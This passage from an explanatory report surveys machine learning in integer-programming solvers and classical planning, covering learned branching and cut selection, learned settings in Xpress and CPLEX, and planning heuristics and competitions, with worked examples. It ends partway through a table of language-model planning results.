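| Set covering | 9.0 / 6.6 | 60 / 42 | 1,677 / 1,490 |
| Combinatorial auctions | 2.7 / 1.9 | 17 / 10 | 136 / 114 |
| Facility location | 27 / 22 | 156 / 121 | 632 / 563 |
| Independent set | 8.8 / 6.4 | 111 / 193 | 2,046 / 2,024 |

In three families, the network cut solving time by 23 to 41 percent on medium problems and 11 to 16 percent on large ones, compared with SCIP's rule. The exception was independent set, where SCIP's rule solved all 100 medium runs within the one-hour limit and the network solved 82. On large problems, SCIP's rule solved 42 and the network 29. When Gasse and colleagues tried still larger problems, the network's performance dropped, but a network trained on medium problems did well on them.

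This was the first time a learned branching rule had beaten the default rule of a nearly complete solver, with its simplifications and solution-finding heuristics switched on. *ML4CO* (2021) reports that the same kind of network still gave state-of-the-art results two years later when properly tuned and trained on suitable data. But the networks in these comparisons ran on a graphics processor, which SCIP does not use.

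### When a smaller tree takes longer

Leaving aside the other work a solver does, the time for a search is roughly

$$\text{time} = \text{nodes} \times (\text{relaxation time} + \text{decision time}).$$

In a hypothetical example, a search with an engineered rule needs 10,000 nodes. Solving the relaxation takes 5 milliseconds per node and choosing a variable takes 0.2, so the search takes 52 seconds. A learned rule reduces the tree to 8,000 nodes. If it takes 1 millisecond per decision, the search is faster, at 48 seconds. If it takes 4 milliseconds, the search is much slower, at 72 seconds, even though the tree still has only 8,000 nodes. The two searches take the same time when each learned decision takes 1.5 milliseconds.

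Gasse and colleagues had already found that networks with more layers made slightly better decisions and produced slightly smaller trees, but the searches took longer overall. They therefore chose a smaller network.

In *Hybrid Models for Learning to Branch*, Gupta, Gasse and colleagues (2020) tested how the graph network performs without a graphics processor, since many users of these solvers don't have one. On medium set covering problems, the network needed 1,013 nodes, compared with 1,129 for SCIP's default rule. But on an ordinary processor, the network took 242 seconds and SCIP took 95 seconds. With a graphics processor, the network took 54 seconds.

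To fix this, they ran the graph network only once, on the original problem. A subproblem differs from the original by a few tightened limits, so most of what the network extracts at the start remains relevant. At each later node, a much smaller network combines that information with a few easily computed statistics about the candidates. On the same medium problems, this hybrid needed 1,131 nodes, about as many as SCIP, but took 64 seconds. The time saved here came from faster decisions, because SCIP's rule spends time on trial relaxations.

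The advantage shrank on larger problems in some families. The hybrid took 1,843 seconds on large set covering problems, compared with 1,888 for SCIP's rule. On large auction problems it was slightly slower than SCIP's rule, taking 217 seconds compared with 211.

### Smaller models, better results

If fast decisions matter that much, branching may not need the graph network. Bayramoğlu and colleagues replaced it with a model that predicts a variable's strong branching score as a weighted sum of simple features, their squares and the products of pairs of them. The features include the variable's pseudocosts and how far its value is from a whole number. They trained the model with the lasso, a method that penalizes large weights and drives many of them to exactly zero. The resulting model has about 1,300 to 2,000 weights, compared with 64,000 in the graph network, and runs as ordinary code on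 a CPU, much as a branching rule written by a person or a language model would.

The sparse model imitates strong branching slightly less accurately than the graph network does. On set covering, its first choice matched strong branching's 58 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the graph network. The sparse model was still faster. The table shows mean solving times in seconds on the largest problems in the same four families.

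| Family | SCIP's default | Graph network, ordinary processor | Graph network, graphics processor | Sparse model, trained on small problems | Sparse model, trained on large problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 1,281 | 3,250 | 1,515 | 1,196 | 1,205 |
| Combinatorial auctions | 137 | 160 | 120 | 110 | 103 |
| Facility location | 633 | 717 | 640 | 589 | 561 |
| Independent set | 1,173 | 1,982 | 1,818 | 974 | 500 |

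Even with a graphics processor, the graph network was slower than SCIP's default in three of the four families, whereas in the 2019 experiments it had been at least slightly faster in all of them. Bayramoğlu and colleagues used SCIP 8.0, while Gasse and colleagues had used version 6.0.1, so improvements to the solver may have eliminated part of the network's lead. It is hard to say how much, because the hardware and the software around the network also differed.

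The sparse model was faster on average than SCIP's default in every family, by margins ranging from 6 or 7 percent on large set covering problems to more than half on large independent set problems. Despite this last speedup, the model trained on large independent set problems solved 40 of the 100 runs within an hour, one fewer than SCIP.

The sparse model also needs little training data. To train it on large problems, Bayramoğlu and colleagues solved between 5 and 27 of them per family, while the graph network's training data came from thousands of small ones. A company with a few dozen past planning problems could realistically train the sparse model on them. Similarly, in SAT, the learning method built into winning solvers was a bandit rule that takes a few operations to update.

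### Outside the training family

Gasse, Gupta and Bayramoğlu, each with colleagues, trained one model per problem family and tested it on new problems from the same family, changing only the size. Their results do not show how a model trained on auctions would branch on a depot problem, and Gupta and colleagues state that such a policy suits only the class of problems it was trained on. They consider this reasonable because most users solve one type of problem over and over. They also concede that comparing a specialized rule with SCIP's general-purpose one is "not completely fair".

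A fairer test lets the engineered solver specialize too. In *Solving Mixed Integer Programs Using Neural Networks*, Nair, Bartunov and colleagues at DeepMind and Google (2020) tuned SCIP's settings separately for each of their datasets. These included problems from Google's production systems and MIPLIB, the standard collection of varied MIP instances. Many had more than 100,000 variables, which makes strong branching too slow even for generating training data. The team therefore wrote a version that solves many of the trial relaxations approximately and in parallel on a graphics processor. On one dataset, it produced 12 times as much training data in the same time.

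On four datasets, the learned branching rule left an average gap between the proven bound and the best known value 2 to 20 times smaller than SCIP's rule did at long time limits. On the others, the two rules were about equal. These are large gains over a tuned baseline on realistic problems. But each dataset still had its own network, trained and tested on problems from the same source. Nair and colleagues also report an improvement on MIPLIB, but it is for their full system, which includes a second network that proposes solutions, so it does not isolate the effect of branching.

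*Learning Branching Policies for MILPs with Proximal Policy Optimization* (Ben Mhamed, Kamal-Idrissi and El Fallah Seghrouchni, 2025) presents TGPPO, a system intended to learn a branching rule for a mix of problem types. TGPPO uses reinforcement learning instead of imitating an expert. Its reward depends on the size of the search tree relative to the tree SCIP's default rule produced for the same problem. It was trained on 25 problems from public collections, each under five random seeds, and tested on 66 others, including scheduling, auction and facility location problems.

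TGPPO explored fewer nodes than the best earlier learned rule on 26 of the 33 easier test problems. Against SCIP's default it did so on only 6. The averages are less flattering still:

| Branching rule | Mean nodes, easier test problems |
|---|---|
| SCIP's default | 731 |
| Best earlier learned rule | 1,318 |
| TGPPO | 1,589 |
| Pseudocosts alone | 1,822 |
| Random choice | 4,787 |

TGPPO won most of its head-to-head comparisons with the earlier learned rule but had a worse average because it did very badly on a few problems. It used 1,315 nodes on one of them, while SCIP's default and the earlier rule each used a single node.

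Node counts probably exaggerate SCIP's lead. Its default rule uses some strong branching, and Bayramoğlu and colleagues warn that side effects of those trial relaxations can make the size of its trees understate the work done. On the 33 harder problems, Ben Mhamed and colleagues added up the optimality gap over the running time instead of counting nodes. TGPPO did better than SCIP's default on just under half of these problems, but its average was about 50 percent worse. Ben Mhamed and colleagues also switched off SCIP's solution-finding heuristics and gave the solver the optimal value in advance. This isolates the effect of branching, but users don't have the optimal value before the search.

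A solver can avoid the problem of unfamiliar families by learning from the problem it is solving. Bayramoğlu and colleagues describe a 2016 method by Khalil and colleagues that runs strong branching for the first part of a search, trains a simple ranking model on the results, and uses the model to choose variables from then on. It was competitive with a commercial solver on a MIPLIB benchmark. Reliability branching follows the same plan but uses averages instead of a trained model, so this kind of learning differs little from the engineered rule.

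There is little evidence about how the newer methods compare with commercial solvers. All five teams built their branching rules into SCIP. Nair and colleagues say they used it because it has a permissive licence and lets researchers access its internal state, and they had no commercial solver with both. A learned rule that beats SCIP's default may not beat a commercial solver's.

### Small errors and exponential trees

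Most of these models learn to imitate strong branching, and researchers evaluate them partly by how often they imitate it successfully. Cheng and Basu (2026), in *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut*, prove that close imitation does not guarantee a small tree. For each $n \ge 3$, they construct a problem that strong branching solves with at most $2n + 1$ nodes. For any error $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a rule whose scores differ from those of strong branching by at most $\varepsilon$ at every node that either rule visits, but which needs at least $2^{n+1} - 1$ nodes. When $n = 20$, strong branching needs at most 41 nodes and the other rule needs at least 2,097,151.

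The problem consists of $n$ separate blocks, each with five binary variables. One variable in each block, $b$, is the most important for solving it. With $n = 20$, the relaxation gives each block a value of 175 before any branching, while the block's best integer solution is worth 168. The whole problem therefore starts with a bound of 3,500 and has an optimum of 3,360.

Once the solver splits on $b$, the block needs no further splits. If $b = 0$, the block's relaxation value drops to 168 and all its variables take whole values. If $b = 1$, the block contributes only 34, so the total is at most 3,359, just below the optimum, and the solver can discard that side. Each of the 20 splits adds two nodes, one of which can be discarded, for a total of 41 nodes including the original problem.

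Splitting on $y$, another variable in the block, is a poor choice. Whether $y$ is 0 or 1, the block's relaxation has a value of 172 and $b$ is still fractional. After the solver has split on $y$ in all 20 blocks, it has $2^{20}$ subproblems, each with a bound of $20 \times 172 = 3{,}440$. That is above 3,360, so the solver cannot discard any of them.

Cheng and Basu shrink the profits so that a tiny error is enough to switch the good choice to the bad one. Every improvement in the bound becomes smaller than $\eta$, the constant in the strong branching score, so every candidate scores exactly $\eta^2$. Strong branching breaks the tie by taking the first variable on the list, which is a $b$. Raising the score of every $y$ by $\varepsilon/2$ changes the choice to a $y$ at every step.

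Another of their theorems addresses the objection that strong branching has no useful information here and gets its small tree from the order of the list. It leaves the profits at their original size. For $n = 20$, $b$ then scores $7 \times 141 = 987$ and $y$ only $3 \times 3 = 9$, so strong branching chooses $b$ because of its score. A rule that chooses differently at $k$ of the nodes strong branching visits can produce a tree of at least $2^{k+1} n / 7$ nodes. With ten such differences, the tree can have more than 5,800 nodes instead of 41.

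However, the ten mistakes are counted along the path strong branching would have taken. In the much larger tree that this rule builds, it makes the wrong choice at 1,023 nodes, and the blow-up that Cheng and Basu prove is only proportional to that larger count. Models like these are usually scored for accuracy on nodes collected from the expert's searches. The theorem mainly shows that such a test can miss most of the errors a model will make when it runs the search itself.

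Cheng and Basu describe their results as worst cases that "do not contradict empirical success on structured instance distributions", and the experiments support this. On the smallest set covering problems that Bayramoğlu and colleagues tested, the graph network disagreed with strong branching's first choice more than a third of the time, yet its trees averaged 137 nodes, compared with 123 for strong branching. In many of these disagreements, the network probably still ranked strong branching's choice highly, since Gasse and colleagues found that choice among their network's top five 92 percent of the time on set covering.

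Nobody can yet predict which problems are forgiving in this way. Cheng and Basu suggest testing a learned rule by slightly perturbing its scores, breaking ties differently or changing a few decisions, and seeing how much the trees grow. They also recommend training on the size of the whole tree, which is close to what TGPPO does. This removes the mismatch between what the model learns and what the user wants, but the model must then discover good branching without a teacher to imitate, and TGPPO's results on mixed problems suggest that this is hard.

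## Learning cuts, heuristics and settings in integer programming

Besides branching, an integer programming solver tightens its relaxation with extra constraints, looks for good whole-number solutions and chooses settings for the search. Researchers have tried to apply learning to all three tasks, but the learned components that reached commercial solvers mostly make simple choices about settings.

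### One cut, worked through

A cutting plane, or cut, is an added constraint that removes fractional solutions and no whole-number ones. The furniture workshop from the branching example earns 5 per table and 4 per chair, with the constraints $x + y \le 5$ for storage and $10x + 6y \le 45$ for hours. Its relaxation has the solution $x = 3.75$, $y = 1.25$. Adding half of the storage constraint to a quarter of the hours constraint gives

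$$3x + 2y \le 13.75.$$

Since $x$ and $y$ must be whole numbers, $3x + 2y$ is a whole number too, so $3x + 2y \le 13$ is a valid cut. The fractional plan violates it. When the solver adds the cut and solves the relaxation again, it gets 3 tables and 2 chairs, the optimal plan. Without the cut, the search needed five nodes.

Ralph Gomory's method, from around 1960, derives one such cut from each variable with a fractional value. The cut above comes from $x$, and the one from $y$ is $8x + 5y \le 36$, which lowers the bound on profit only from 23.75 to 23.67.

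Solvers generate many more cuts than they need, because generating a cut is far cheaper than solving a relaxation. With too few cuts, the search tree is large. With too many, every relaxation takes longer to solve and rounding errors become more likely. The solver therefore ranks the candidates by scores that are quick to compute. For a cut $\alpha^\top x \le \beta$, a fractional solution $x^*$ and an objective $c$, two common scores are

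$$\text{efficacy} = \frac{\alpha^\top x^* - \beta}{\|\alpha\|}, \qquad \text{parallelism} = \frac{|\alpha^\top c|}{\|\alpha\|\,\|c\|}.$$

Efficacy is the distance from the fractional solution to the edge of the cut. It is $0.75/\sqrt{13} \approx 0.21$ for the first furniture cut and $0.25/\sqrt{89} \approx 0.03$ for the second. Parallelism is 1 when the cut's edge is at right angles to the direction in which the objective improves fastest. Both furniture cuts have parallelism above 0.99, so the choice between them depends on efficacy.

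*Interpretable Cutting Plane Selection for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming Using Genetic Programming* (Maudet, Da Cunha and Danoy, 2026) describes how SCIP combines these scores with two others: the distance to the cut in the direction of the best known solution, and the share of the cut's variables that must be whole numbers. Solvers also discard cuts that are nearly parallel to a higher-ranked one. The two furniture cuts are nearly parallel, so a solver would probably keep only the first.

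### Learning to select cuts

Tang, Agrawal and Faenza (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Integer Programming*, trained a neural network to pick one Gomory cut at a time and tested it on four types of randomly generated problem. The network compares each candidate cut with the constraints already in the problem, and its reward is the improvement in the bound. In the table, the best simple rule's result is before the slash and the network's is after it. "Gap closed" is the share of the distance between the first relaxation's value and the true optimum that the cuts eliminated.

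| Problem type | Cuts needed, small problems | Gap closed, medium | Gap closed, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing | 34 / 14 | 20% / 55% | 5% / 11% |
| Production planning | 44 / 10 | 56% / 88% | 38% / 68% |
| Binary packing | 81 / 22 | 41% / 95% | 23% / 61% |
| Maximum cut | 47 / 13 | 62% / 86% | 56% / 57% |

The large gains were measured against weak baselines. On the small planning and binary packing problems, choosing a cut at random was the best of the four simple rules. Even the "large" problems had at most 121 variables. To test the network together with branching, Tang and colleagues wrote their own search without the usual heuristics, so the experiment did not compare the network with a complete solver's cut selection.

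They also found that learned cut selection can produce a wrong answer. A correctly computed cut never removes a whole-number solution, but rounding errors can make a cut slightly too tight. The network had learned to add cuts aggressively, and on some problem types its cuts removed the optimal solution in as many as 20 percent of instances. A rule that stopped adding cuts once they had little effect eliminated these failures.

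Deza and Khalil (2023), in *Machine Learning for Cutting Planes in Integer Programming*, credit this work as the first to learn cut selection and note that many later methods outperform it. One of the more complete successors is HEM, a pair of neural networks that decide how many cuts to add and in what order. When Maudet and colleagues tested HEM inside SCIP on seven classes of problem, it took about twice as long on average as a scoring formula they had evolved automatically. That formula was only 6 percent faster than SCIP's default, so HEM was also much slower than the default. It was about as slow as using no cuts at all. The test was demanding because its problems took 41 times as long to solve as the training problems.

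Andrea Lodi, who helped develop the graph network for branching, describes learned cut selection as "still at the demonstration level" in *Optima 107* (Anjos, Lodi and Parmentier, 2025), a newsletter of the Mathematical Optimization Society. He says that cut selection, unlike branching, has no good expert to imitate. Cuts probably work as a group, so the value of one depends on which others the solver adds.

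### A better bound and a larger tree

In cut selection, the nearest equivalent of strong branching is to add each cut in turn, solve the relaxation again and measure how much the bound improves. Paulus and colleagues (2022) trained a network to imitate this procedure. Cheng and Basu prove that even a perfect imitation can select poor cuts.

Their example consists of identical blocks, each with two binary variables and the objective $6x + 5y$. A block's best whole-number solution is $x = 1$, $y = 0$, worth 6. The relaxation's best solution is $x = 0.9$, $y = 0.5$, worth 7.9. Each block has two candidate cuts, and the solver may add as many cuts in total as there are blocks.

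| Cut | Efficacy | Block's bound after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| $20y - 7x \le 0$ | 0.175 | 7.75 |
| $13x + 10y \le 14$ | 0.165 | 6.75 |

A solver that ranks cuts by bound improvement adds $13x + 10y \le 14$ in every block. With 90 blocks, strong branching then needs at least 6,139 nodes. A solver that ranks cuts by efficacy adds $20y - 7x \le 0$ instead, and the tree has at most 181 nodes. With 180 blocks, the first solver needs at least about 6.3 million nodes and the second needs at most 361.

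The cut $20y - 7x \le 0$ barely moves the bound, but it makes $y = 1$ impossible because $7x$ can never reach 20, so one split on $y$ settles the block. After the other cut, both variables are fractional and both sides of a split stay open. Setting $x = 0$ greatly reduces one block's value, but the bound on every other unsettled block is still 0.75 above its true value. With enough such blocks, the total bound stays above the optimum, and the solver can't discard that side.

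Closing most of the gap does not guarantee a small tree either. Cheng and Basu construct a problem with 60 variables that the solver finishes at a single node after adding 20 particular cuts. If the solver loosens each cut by an arbitrarily small amount, the cuts still close almost the whole gap, but even the smallest possible tree has more than two million nodes. In practice, developers loosen cuts slightly to protect against rounding errors. These are worst cases, and Cheng and Basu point to experiments in which trees often shrank once cuts had closed much of the gap.

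Turner, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Cutting Plane Selection with Analytic Centers and Multiregression*, show that when a relaxation has several optimal solutions, efficacy can favour a cut that removes only the one the solver happened to find, which leaves the bound unchanged.

### Good solutions early

Primal heuristics look for good whole-number solutions before the search reaches them, so that the solver can discard subproblems sooner. Lodi describes three ways to add learning to these heuristics.

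A model can predict the values of some variables, which the solver fixes while it optimizes the rest. If a model predicted three tables for the furniture workshop, the solver would only have to choose the number of chairs and would find the optimal plan at once. Ding and colleagues (2020) took this approach, and the solution-proposing network in Nair and colleagues' system has the same purpose. A model can also choose which part of an existing solution to reopen and improve, as in work by Song and colleagues (2020), or decide when and for how long to run the dozens of heuristics that a solver already has, as Chmiela and colleagues (2021) proposed.

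A poor prediction only wastes time, provided the solver later releases the variables it fixed. The benefit of a good prediction is also limited, because even after finding the best solution, the solver still has to prove that nothing better exists, and on many problems the proof takes most of the time.

### What makes a decision suitable for learning

Timo Berthold works at FICO, which sells the commercial solver Xpress. In *Machine Learning in MIP Solvers* (2024), he listed about 50 papers on learning and optimization and noted that only a few of the methods had been implemented in general-purpose solvers and switched on by default. He also said that a single-digit percentage improvement on a varied test set is a "celebrated success". Papers on one problem family report much larger gains, of 20 or 40 percent, but a general-purpose solver has to do well on problems its developers have never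 seen.

The obstacles he listed included highly variable running times, no reliable record of the right decision, sophisticated rules already in place, and uncertainty about which features to give a model. His team therefore started with scaling, where the solver chooses between two options, experts knew which features mattered, and no good rule existed. Branching doesn't meet at least the last of these conditions, because reliability branching is already a good rule.

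Scaling means multiplying the rows and columns of a problem by constants so that its numbers are similar in size. In Berthold's example, a business makes boxes and chess pieces and must buy tools for each. If $b$ is 1 when it buys the tools for boxes, the number of boxes satisfies $x \le 100b$. Counting boxes in hundreds turns this into $x' \le b$, which is the same constraint without the large number. Scaling matters because a computer rounds at every step. The condition number, which bounds how much a small change in the data can change the solution, is about 245 for part of this problem.

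Xpress could use either of two standard methods. Equilibrium scaling divides each row, then each column, by its largest entry, and here it leaves the condition number at 245. Curtis-Reid scaling chooses row factors $R_i$ and column factors $C_j$ to minimize

$$\sum_{i,j} \left(\log\left(R_i C_j |A_{ij}|\right)\right)^2$$

over the nonzero entries $A_{ij}$, which brings them all as close to 1 as possible. In the example, it reduces the condition number to 25. Neither method is always best, so Xpress tries both and uses a linear regression to predict which will be more stable. The inputs are differences in how widely the numbers are spread, and the training data came from thousands of customers' problems.

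On numerically difficult problems, the learned choice reduced failures of the two main versions of the simplex method, which solves the relaxations, by 64 and 67 percent. It reduced inconsistent results by 35 percent. Xpress also became about 10 percent faster on FICO's simplex tests. Berthold says that numerical failures are the second most common reason for support requests, after performance, so the extra reliability may matter more to customers than the modest speedup.

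### Warnings about unreliable arithmetic

Xpress can summarize the risk of rounding trouble in an "attention level" between 0 and 1. Computing it takes so long that the feature is off by default. FICO therefore trained a regression forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees, to estimate the level just after the first relaxation. If the estimate is high, Xpress prints a warning. In a test on 1,558 problems, it gave these results:

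| | Level was low | Level was high |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1,393 | 2 |
| Warning | 35 | 128 |

The forest missed 2 of the 130 risky problems. About one warning in five was a false alarm, which takes the user some time to investigate but doesn't change the solver's answer.

### Local cuts and the limits of a perfect prediction

A solver can generate cuts only at the start or continue throughout the search. Cuts made later, called local cuts, can shrink the tree, but they make the relaxations slower to solve and interfere with some of the solver's other techniques. In *Learning to Use Local Cuts*, Berthold, Francobaldi and Hendel (2022) found that on a standard collection of problems Xpress was 27 percent faster on average with local cuts, but significantly faster without them on 22 percent of the problems. A predictor that always made the right choice would have reduced the average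 running time by 11 percent compared with always using local cuts.

Even a perfect model can save only 11 percent here, because on most problems the default is already right or the choice makes little difference. This limit helps explain why developers celebrate small gains.

The team trained a regression forest to predict how much faster or slower the solver would be without local cuts. Training it to predict only the faster option would have given a tie the same weight as a tenfold difference. In the first test, the forest reduced running time by 3.3 percent, but the training set contained the test problems with their rows and columns shuffled, so the result was weak evidence of how the model would perform on new problems.

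Berthold and colleagues then ran a stronger test on FICO's own evaluation set of 5,530 problems, most of which come from customers. They limited this version of the model to seven features and 50 trees. As a safeguard, it switched off local cuts only if more than 70 percent of the trees agreed. Xpress became 1.44 percent faster overall and solved nine more problems. The model changed the solver's behaviour on only 488 problems, where the time saving was 18 percent. FICO made the model the default in Xpress 8.13.

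For comparison, Gurobi's *More Speed, More Ways to Solve* reports an improvement of 8.2 percent on MIP problems from version 12.0 to 13.0 of its solver, and 15.9 percent on those that take more than 100 seconds. FICO reports 14 and 24 percent for Xpress 9.8 over 9.5. Neither company attributes its gain to particular components, but a learned rule that yields 1.44 percent is a small part of the progress a solver makes over several releases.

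Turner and colleagues trained a model to predict which of eight cut-selection scores would work best for each problem in the solver SCIP. Berthold reports that the model led to smaller search trees and less erratic performance, but longer average running times.

### Learned components in 2026

Lodi considers the choice of settings and preprocessing to be the area where learning has had the most effect on solvers. His main example is IBM's CPLEX. Some problems have products of variables in the objective, and the solver can either keep them or replace each with a new variable and extra constraints. For binary variables, $xy$ becomes a variable $z$ with

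$$z \le x, \qquad z \le y, \qquad z \ge x + y - 1.$$

Linearizing a mixed-integer quadratic program can make it much easier or much harder to solve, and nobody has a good theory of which to expect. Lodi and two colleagues solved many problems with and without linearization and trained a classifier on the results. CPLEX has used the classifier by default since version 12.10. Like scaling, linearization was an either-or decision without a good existing rule.

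Among the four solvers that users now compare most often, Xpress has the best-documented learned components. Gurobi has published less about its internal rules. Its manual lists a parameter tuning tool, but the "machine learning" feature that Gurobi announced in 2022 lets users insert their own trained model into a problem as a constraint, for example to represent how a factory responds to its controls, rather than tune the solver. Version 13.0 also lets a heuristic use hints about the values of variables, which a user could train a model to supply. In February 2026, Gurobi appointed Pascal Van Hentenryck, who combines learning with optimization in his research, to lead an AI laboratory. In the announcement, its chief technology officer still called mathematical optimization "the best approach for most decision problems".

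SCIP still selects cuts by its hand-designed formula, and Maudet and colleagues say that Gurobi and CPLEX also typically use handcrafted cut scores. SCIP does include a simple form of learning in Hendel's adaptive large neighbourhood search (2018), a primal heuristic in which a bandit rule chooses between ways of improving a solution. The open-source solver HiGHS appears to have no learned component.

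Lodi gives two reasons why solvers have adopted these simpler models but not neural networks. Neural networks often do badly outside the class of problems they were trained on, and they run best on graphics processors, which would have to exchange data with the solver's ordinary processor at every node. Both reasons also apply to the branching networks.

### Tuning for one company's problems

Many companies solve nearly the same problem every day with new data, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or delivery addresses. They can specialize a solver for that problem by tuning its settings, without changing its code. A solver with 50 on-off settings has about $10^{15}$ combinations, too many to try them all. An algorithm configuration program runs some of them on a sample of the company's past problems, drops those that do badly and tries variations on the rest. It should then test the best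 combination on problems it has not used, since settings can overfit a small sample.

*Automated Configuration of Mixed Integer Programming Solvers* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2010) applied a general-purpose program for tuning settings to CPLEX, Gurobi and the open-source lp_solve. The program made all three substantially faster on particular types of problem and outperformed CPLEX's own tuning tool.

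Commercial evidence is harder to interpret. FICO says that PepsiCo solved its daily production models in 30 percent less time with Xpress. It also says that upgrading to the newest version saved 15 percent over the previous one. PepsiCo also credits FICO's experts with major gains from fine-tuning the solver. FICO does not say how much of the 30 percent came from tuning, or whether the experts used an automatic tool.

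## Classical planners against learned heuristics and language models

Classical planning researchers have studied for decades how to specialize a program for one family of problems. They hold competitions in which programs train on small tasks from a family and are then tested on larger ones. Researchers have recently applied language models to planning, and some of these models have beaten strong planners.

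### A task with four blocks

Suppose block A is on B, B is on C, and C and D are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on D. A robot arm moves one block at a time and can only lift a block that has nothing on top of it.

A planner represents a state as the set of facts that are true in it. Here the facts are on(A,B), on(B,C), table(C), table(D), clear(A) and clear(D), where "clear" means that nothing is on top. An action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which add some facts and delete others. The initial state is fully known, and no effect is random. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where every goal fact is true.

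Planners read tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard since the first International Planning Competition in 1998. One file describes the domain, meaning the kinds of fact and action that a family of tasks shares. A second file lists the objects, initial state and goal of a single task. In PDDL, moving a block from another block to the table looks like this:

```
(:action move-to-table
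  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x))
  :effect (and (table ?x) (clear ?y) (not (on ?x ?y))))
```

The shortest plan for the four blocks has three steps: put A on the table, put B on D, and put A back on B. If every step counts equally, an optimal planner must return a plan of this length, while a satisficing planner may return any valid plan. The number of possible arrangements grows from 73 with four blocks to about 59 million with ten. In 1994, Tom Bylander proved that planning is PSPACE-complete in general, which makes it at least as hard as SAT.

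### Ignoring the deletions

Most planners search from state to state, guided by a heuristic that estimates how much work remains. Many of these heuristics use delete relaxation, which solves an easier version of the task where actions add facts but never delete any.

With the four blocks, moving A to the table adds table(A) and clear(B). In the relaxed version, on(A,B) also stays true, so A is in two places at once. B is now clear and can move onto D, which adds on(B,D). Both goal facts are true after two actions, so the estimate is 2. The real plan needs a third action because A has to go back on B.

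The FF heuristic, which Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel published in 2001, finds a relaxed plan like this one and uses its cost as the estimate. The plan may not be the shortest relaxed plan, which is hard to find. The additive heuristic adds up the estimated cost of each goal fact without building a plan, and it also gives 2 here.

Delete relaxation works badly when actions use something up. In Spanner, a competition domain, a worker walks down a one-way corridor collecting spanners, each of which can tighten only one nut at the far end. Without deletions, one spanner tightens every nut, and the worker can return to any earlier location. The heuristic therefore does not penalize walking past a spanner the task requires.

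### How LAMA combines two heuristics

LAMA, which Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal described in *The LAMA Planner* (2010), is a satisficing planner that researchers often use as a baseline. It combines the FF heuristic with a count of landmarks, facts that must be true at some point in every plan.

In the block task, clear(B) is a landmark because B cannot move until A is off it. The goal facts on(B,D) and on(A,B) are landmarks too. LAMA also works out orderings between landmarks. Clearing B undoes on(A,B), so B has to reach D before A goes on top of it for the last time. LAMA therefore counts on(A,B) as unfinished, although it is true at the start. That leaves three landmarks, which here equals the length of the shortest plan. On other tasks the count can differ from that length, since one action may achieve several landmarks and some necessary actions achieve none.

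LAMA keeps a separate queue of states for each heuristic instead of averaging the two estimates. It alternates between the queues, expanding the state with the best FF estimate and then the one with the fewest landmarks left. New states go into both queues, so the search can still progress using one heuristic if the other gets stuck. LAMA gives extra priority to actions that appear useful for the relaxed plan or the next landmark. After finding a plan, it searches again with more weight on cost and keeps looking for lower-cost plans until time runs out.

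### From graph networks to counting colours

Much of the early neural work on planning tried to learn a policy, which picks the next action directly. Action Schema Networks, or ASNets, learn a policy by imitating a conventional planner on small tasks from a domain. Later researchers trained graph neural networks to estimate the distance to the goal, so that these estimates could guide an ordinary search.

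A simpler method extracts features with the Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm. It turns the state and goal into a graph that links each fact to the objects it mentions. Every node starts with a colour for its type, such as "goal fact, not yet true". In each round, every node gets a new colour determined by its own colour and its neighbours' colours. After a few rounds, the colour of block B in the example identifies it as a block that has another block on top and is part of an unfinished goal. The program counts the nodes of each colour, and a simple statistical model uses the counts to predict the remaining distance to the goal.

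In *Return to Tradition*, Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux (2024) built a system on Weisfeiler-Leman features that solved more competition tasks than FF in greedy search, which always expands the state with the lowest estimate. *Graph Learning for Planning* (2024) reports that models using these features also outperform graph networks on several measures, often by orders of magnitude. A planning heuristic, like a branching rule in integer programming, runs so many times that a fast model has a large advantage. The features also lose little information compared with a standard graph network, because the network cannot distinguish two graphs that the Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm colours identically. For the same reason, neither method can learn a perfect heuristic for every domain, however much data it gets. *Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Planning* (2025) notes this limit for networks.

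### The 2023 learning competition

The learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition tested learning systems on ten domains. Its organizers, Seipp and Segovia-Aguas, report in *IPC 2023* (2023) that each system had about 99 easy training tasks per domain and up to 24 hours to learn from them. Each system was then tested on 90 tasks per domain, many of them far larger, with 30 minutes and one processor core per task. The score for a solved task was the cost of a reference plan divided by the cost of the system's plan, so the maximum total was about 900.

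| System | Approach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward Stone Soup (baseline) | Runs several planner configurations in turn | 574.1 |
| LAMA (baseline) | FF and landmarks | 517.6 |
| GOFAI (winner) | Learns which actions to leave out of the search | 508.5 |
| HUZAR (runner-up) | Graph network separates good moves from bad | 467.0 |
| Tuned Fast Downward (baseline) | Automatic choice of settings | 445.7 |
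| Vanir | Learns policies that split tasks into easier steps | 342.6 |
| Muninn | Graph network | 226.3 |
| ASNets | Neural policy | 29.1 |

A sixth entrant, NPGP, learned nothing usable in these domains. The winner, GOFAI ("Good Old-Fashioned AI"), scored slightly less than LAMA, which had no training. Learning systems sometimes clearly beat the best baseline in individual domains. Vanir scored 76.3 against 64.4 in Ferry, and GOFAI scored 34.4 against 24.7 in Floortile.

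The totals probably understate what the neural methods could do. Muninn's developers had designed it for graphics processors, which the rules excluded. Every entrant except Muninn crashed immediately in the first test runs, so some of the low scores may reflect unfinished software.

### Language models that write plans

A language model can also read the PDDL files and write a plan without a search program. PlanBench, a benchmark that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2023, tested this on small tasks. Its Blocksworld tasks had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 steps. In a related study that year, Valmeekam's group found that GPT-4, the best model they tried, succeeded on about 12 percent of tasks on average. Performance fell sharply when they replaced the familiar names with unrelated ones, which suggested that the models were relying on remembered text about stacking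 blocks.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave newer models a much harder test. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight competition domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a separate program, VAL, checked every plan. The planners had 30 minutes per task on one processor core. In a second version, random strings replaced all the names, which makes no difference to a planner. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved, including the models added in a 2026 revision.

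| System | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
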